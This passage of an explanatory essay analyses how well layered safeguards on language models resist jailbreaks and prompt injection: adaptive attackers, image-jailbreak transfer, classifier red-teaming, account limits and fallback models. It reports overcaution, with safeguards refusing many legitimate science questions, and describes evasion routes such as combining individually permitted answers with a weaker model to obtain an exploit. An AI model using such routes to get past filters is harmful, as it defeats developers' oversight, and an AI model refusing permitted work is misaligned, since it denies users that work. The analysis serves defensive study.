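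A stronger attacker raises *p* itself. When Gray Swan trained one for the 40 coding scenarios, the success rate per attempt rose from 9.26% to 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5. Opus 5 had looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1, but the stronger attacker succeeded against it far more often. Anthropic points out that this attacker practised on the test scenarios, while real attackers rarely know their target so well and risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair reason not to expect a 57% success rate in practice, but the reversal shows that a low miss rate against one attacker is little guarantee of a low rate against another.

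### Attackers who lack the weights

A developer can also keep the weights secret, so that an attacker cannot calculate which changes would work. This protects the model only if images that defeat other models usually fail on it. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found that images that defeated one model rarely worked on another unless the two were very similar.

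*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If two networks compute the same function but store information differently, as if one had rotated the other's internal coordinates, any change to the input affects both equally. The same change to their internal values does not, because a direction that matters in one network has no special role in the other. With a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the effect on the second network is typically about 1/√*H* of the effect on the first (1.6% for *H* = 4,096), and is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help.

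The researchers argue that an image acts on a language model more like a change to its internal coordinates than like text. In their experiments, text attacks carried over to other multimodal models with success rates from 0 to 100%. Image attacks carried over from one model to another only when the models' internal representations lined up closely.

The analogy isn't perfect, because an image is an input to the whole system. Two multimodal models that replied identically to every possible image would share every adversarial image. Poor transfer therefore means that the models respond differently to unusual images, and they may not always do so.

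Work from 2026 has weakened the earlier finding that attacks transfer poorly between models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports strong transfer. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested images prepared on an open model, with changes of up to 32/255, against three closed models from 2024. Average success rates were 17% for GPT-4o, 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 6% to 12% for an earlier attack. These results show that poor transfer was partly due to the attacks available at the time. They don't show how current systems would do, because the models are old and an automatic judge scored the replies.

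Secrecy also fails if someone steals the weights, or if the developer built the model from an open one that attackers can study. The random noise that Malik and colleagues added to images was similarly limited, helping mainly against attackers who didn't know the whole system.

### Several layers

Most deployed systems supplement the model's own refusals with filters on requests and replies, limits on accounts, and people who review suspicious cases. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if both layers miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

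The published tests fall between these extremes. In coding tasks, a detector that inspects material before the model acts on it stopped about 78% of the attacks that had succeeded against Fable 5.1, and about the same share for the stronger attacker. When Fable 5 worked from a computer's screen, the detector stopped only 23%. The scenarios and attackers also differed, so the visual input may not be the cause. Still, a developer can't assume that a defense works as well on screens as on code.

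The best-documented filters for refusal are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one reading the request and the other reading the reply as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%. Some replies also looked harmless without the request, the same problem as with pairs of images and text, so Cunningham and colleagues had one classifier read the request and reply together.

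Paid testers looked for ways past each system, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if a single approach drew useful answers to more than five of the eight. The older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the combined classifier had 2 in 226,000. At the older system's rate, we would expect about four in 226,000 queries, and there would be two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance, so this comparison is only weak evidence of an improvement.

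The combined classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of an updated version. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to the larger one. It uses about a third as much compute per exchange, so the two together use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger one alone. The final system replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model computes anyway. This system uses a fortieth as much compute as the combined classifier and flags 0.05% of real traffic. A probe also doesn't meet the main assumption of Ball and colleagues' theorem, which concerns filters outside the model.

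In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an approach that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That is encouraging, but Cunningham and colleagues also report that outside experts found universal approaches against the intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. That version had one serious failure per 114,000 queries in the paid tests. Even a rate this low can still matter, because a universal approach, unlike an independent miss, keeps working after someone finds it, until the developer notices.

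Some requests are also harmful only in combination. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and never obtained a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, however, testers obtained one by combining Fable 5.1's answers to individually permitted requests with help from a weaker model. A filter that checks one conversation at a time is unlikely to detect such a combination.

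### Account limits and the people they catch

Closing accounts limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before losing the account, however many attempts they planned. With 50 accounts the chance rises to 63%, so the protection depends on making new accounts hard to get. It also doesn't prevent attempts on an open model that someone runs at home.

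False flags on innocent users accumulate in the same way. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless exchanges at random, someone with 2,000 exchanges would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. Closing accounts at the first flag would drive away many of a service's most regular users, so people have to review the flags. Ten million harmless exchanges a day would give them 5,000 false flags to read. Unless the system holds each flagged reply until someone has checked it, review can only prevent misses after the first.

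The safeguards burden scientists much more than most users, who would hardly notice them, and an average refusal rate hides this difference. In Anthropic's app, Fable 5 refused 0.59% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in a test that left out the additional production filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguarded model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted its refusals as wrong answers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi calls the range of biology questions that trigger the safeguards sometimes comically broad, and notes that users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

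### Limits on what a miss can do

A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5, which as a result performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. If the older model wrongly helps, the attacker gains only what that model can do, and a user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer. But requests that the filters miss go to the stronger model.

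The fallback can also create a new weakness. SC Media reports a test in which an automated attacker, with up to 400 turns per task, succeeded 5.4% of the time against the safeguarded Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple. In the coding tests of prompt injection, the filters, which were meant to prevent a different kind of misuse, sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on a request sent to Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

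Access controls distinguish between users instead of between requests. Anthropic offers a version of the same underlying model with looser safeguards, called Mythos 5.1, to people and organisations it has vetted. This lets legitimate specialists avoid false refusals, and it works as long as the vetting is sound and nobody steals or lends an account.

For models that act on a user's behalf, the developer can restrict the model's actions. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 29 times without extra safeguards. None succeeded once Anthropic added detectors and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. However, the attacks had been developed against an older model, so the test doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who adapted to them. Restricting actions also doesn't help when the reply itself is harmful, since a person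 can follow dangerous instructions without the model taking any action.

Removing dangerous knowledge is meant to handle that case. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, or try to remove it from a trained model, so that the model can give little useful help even if it complies with a harmful request. This works only if the model can't reconstruct the missing knowledge or look it up. Image input makes that harder to ensure, because a user can photograph the relevant pages of a textbook and ask the model to explain them.
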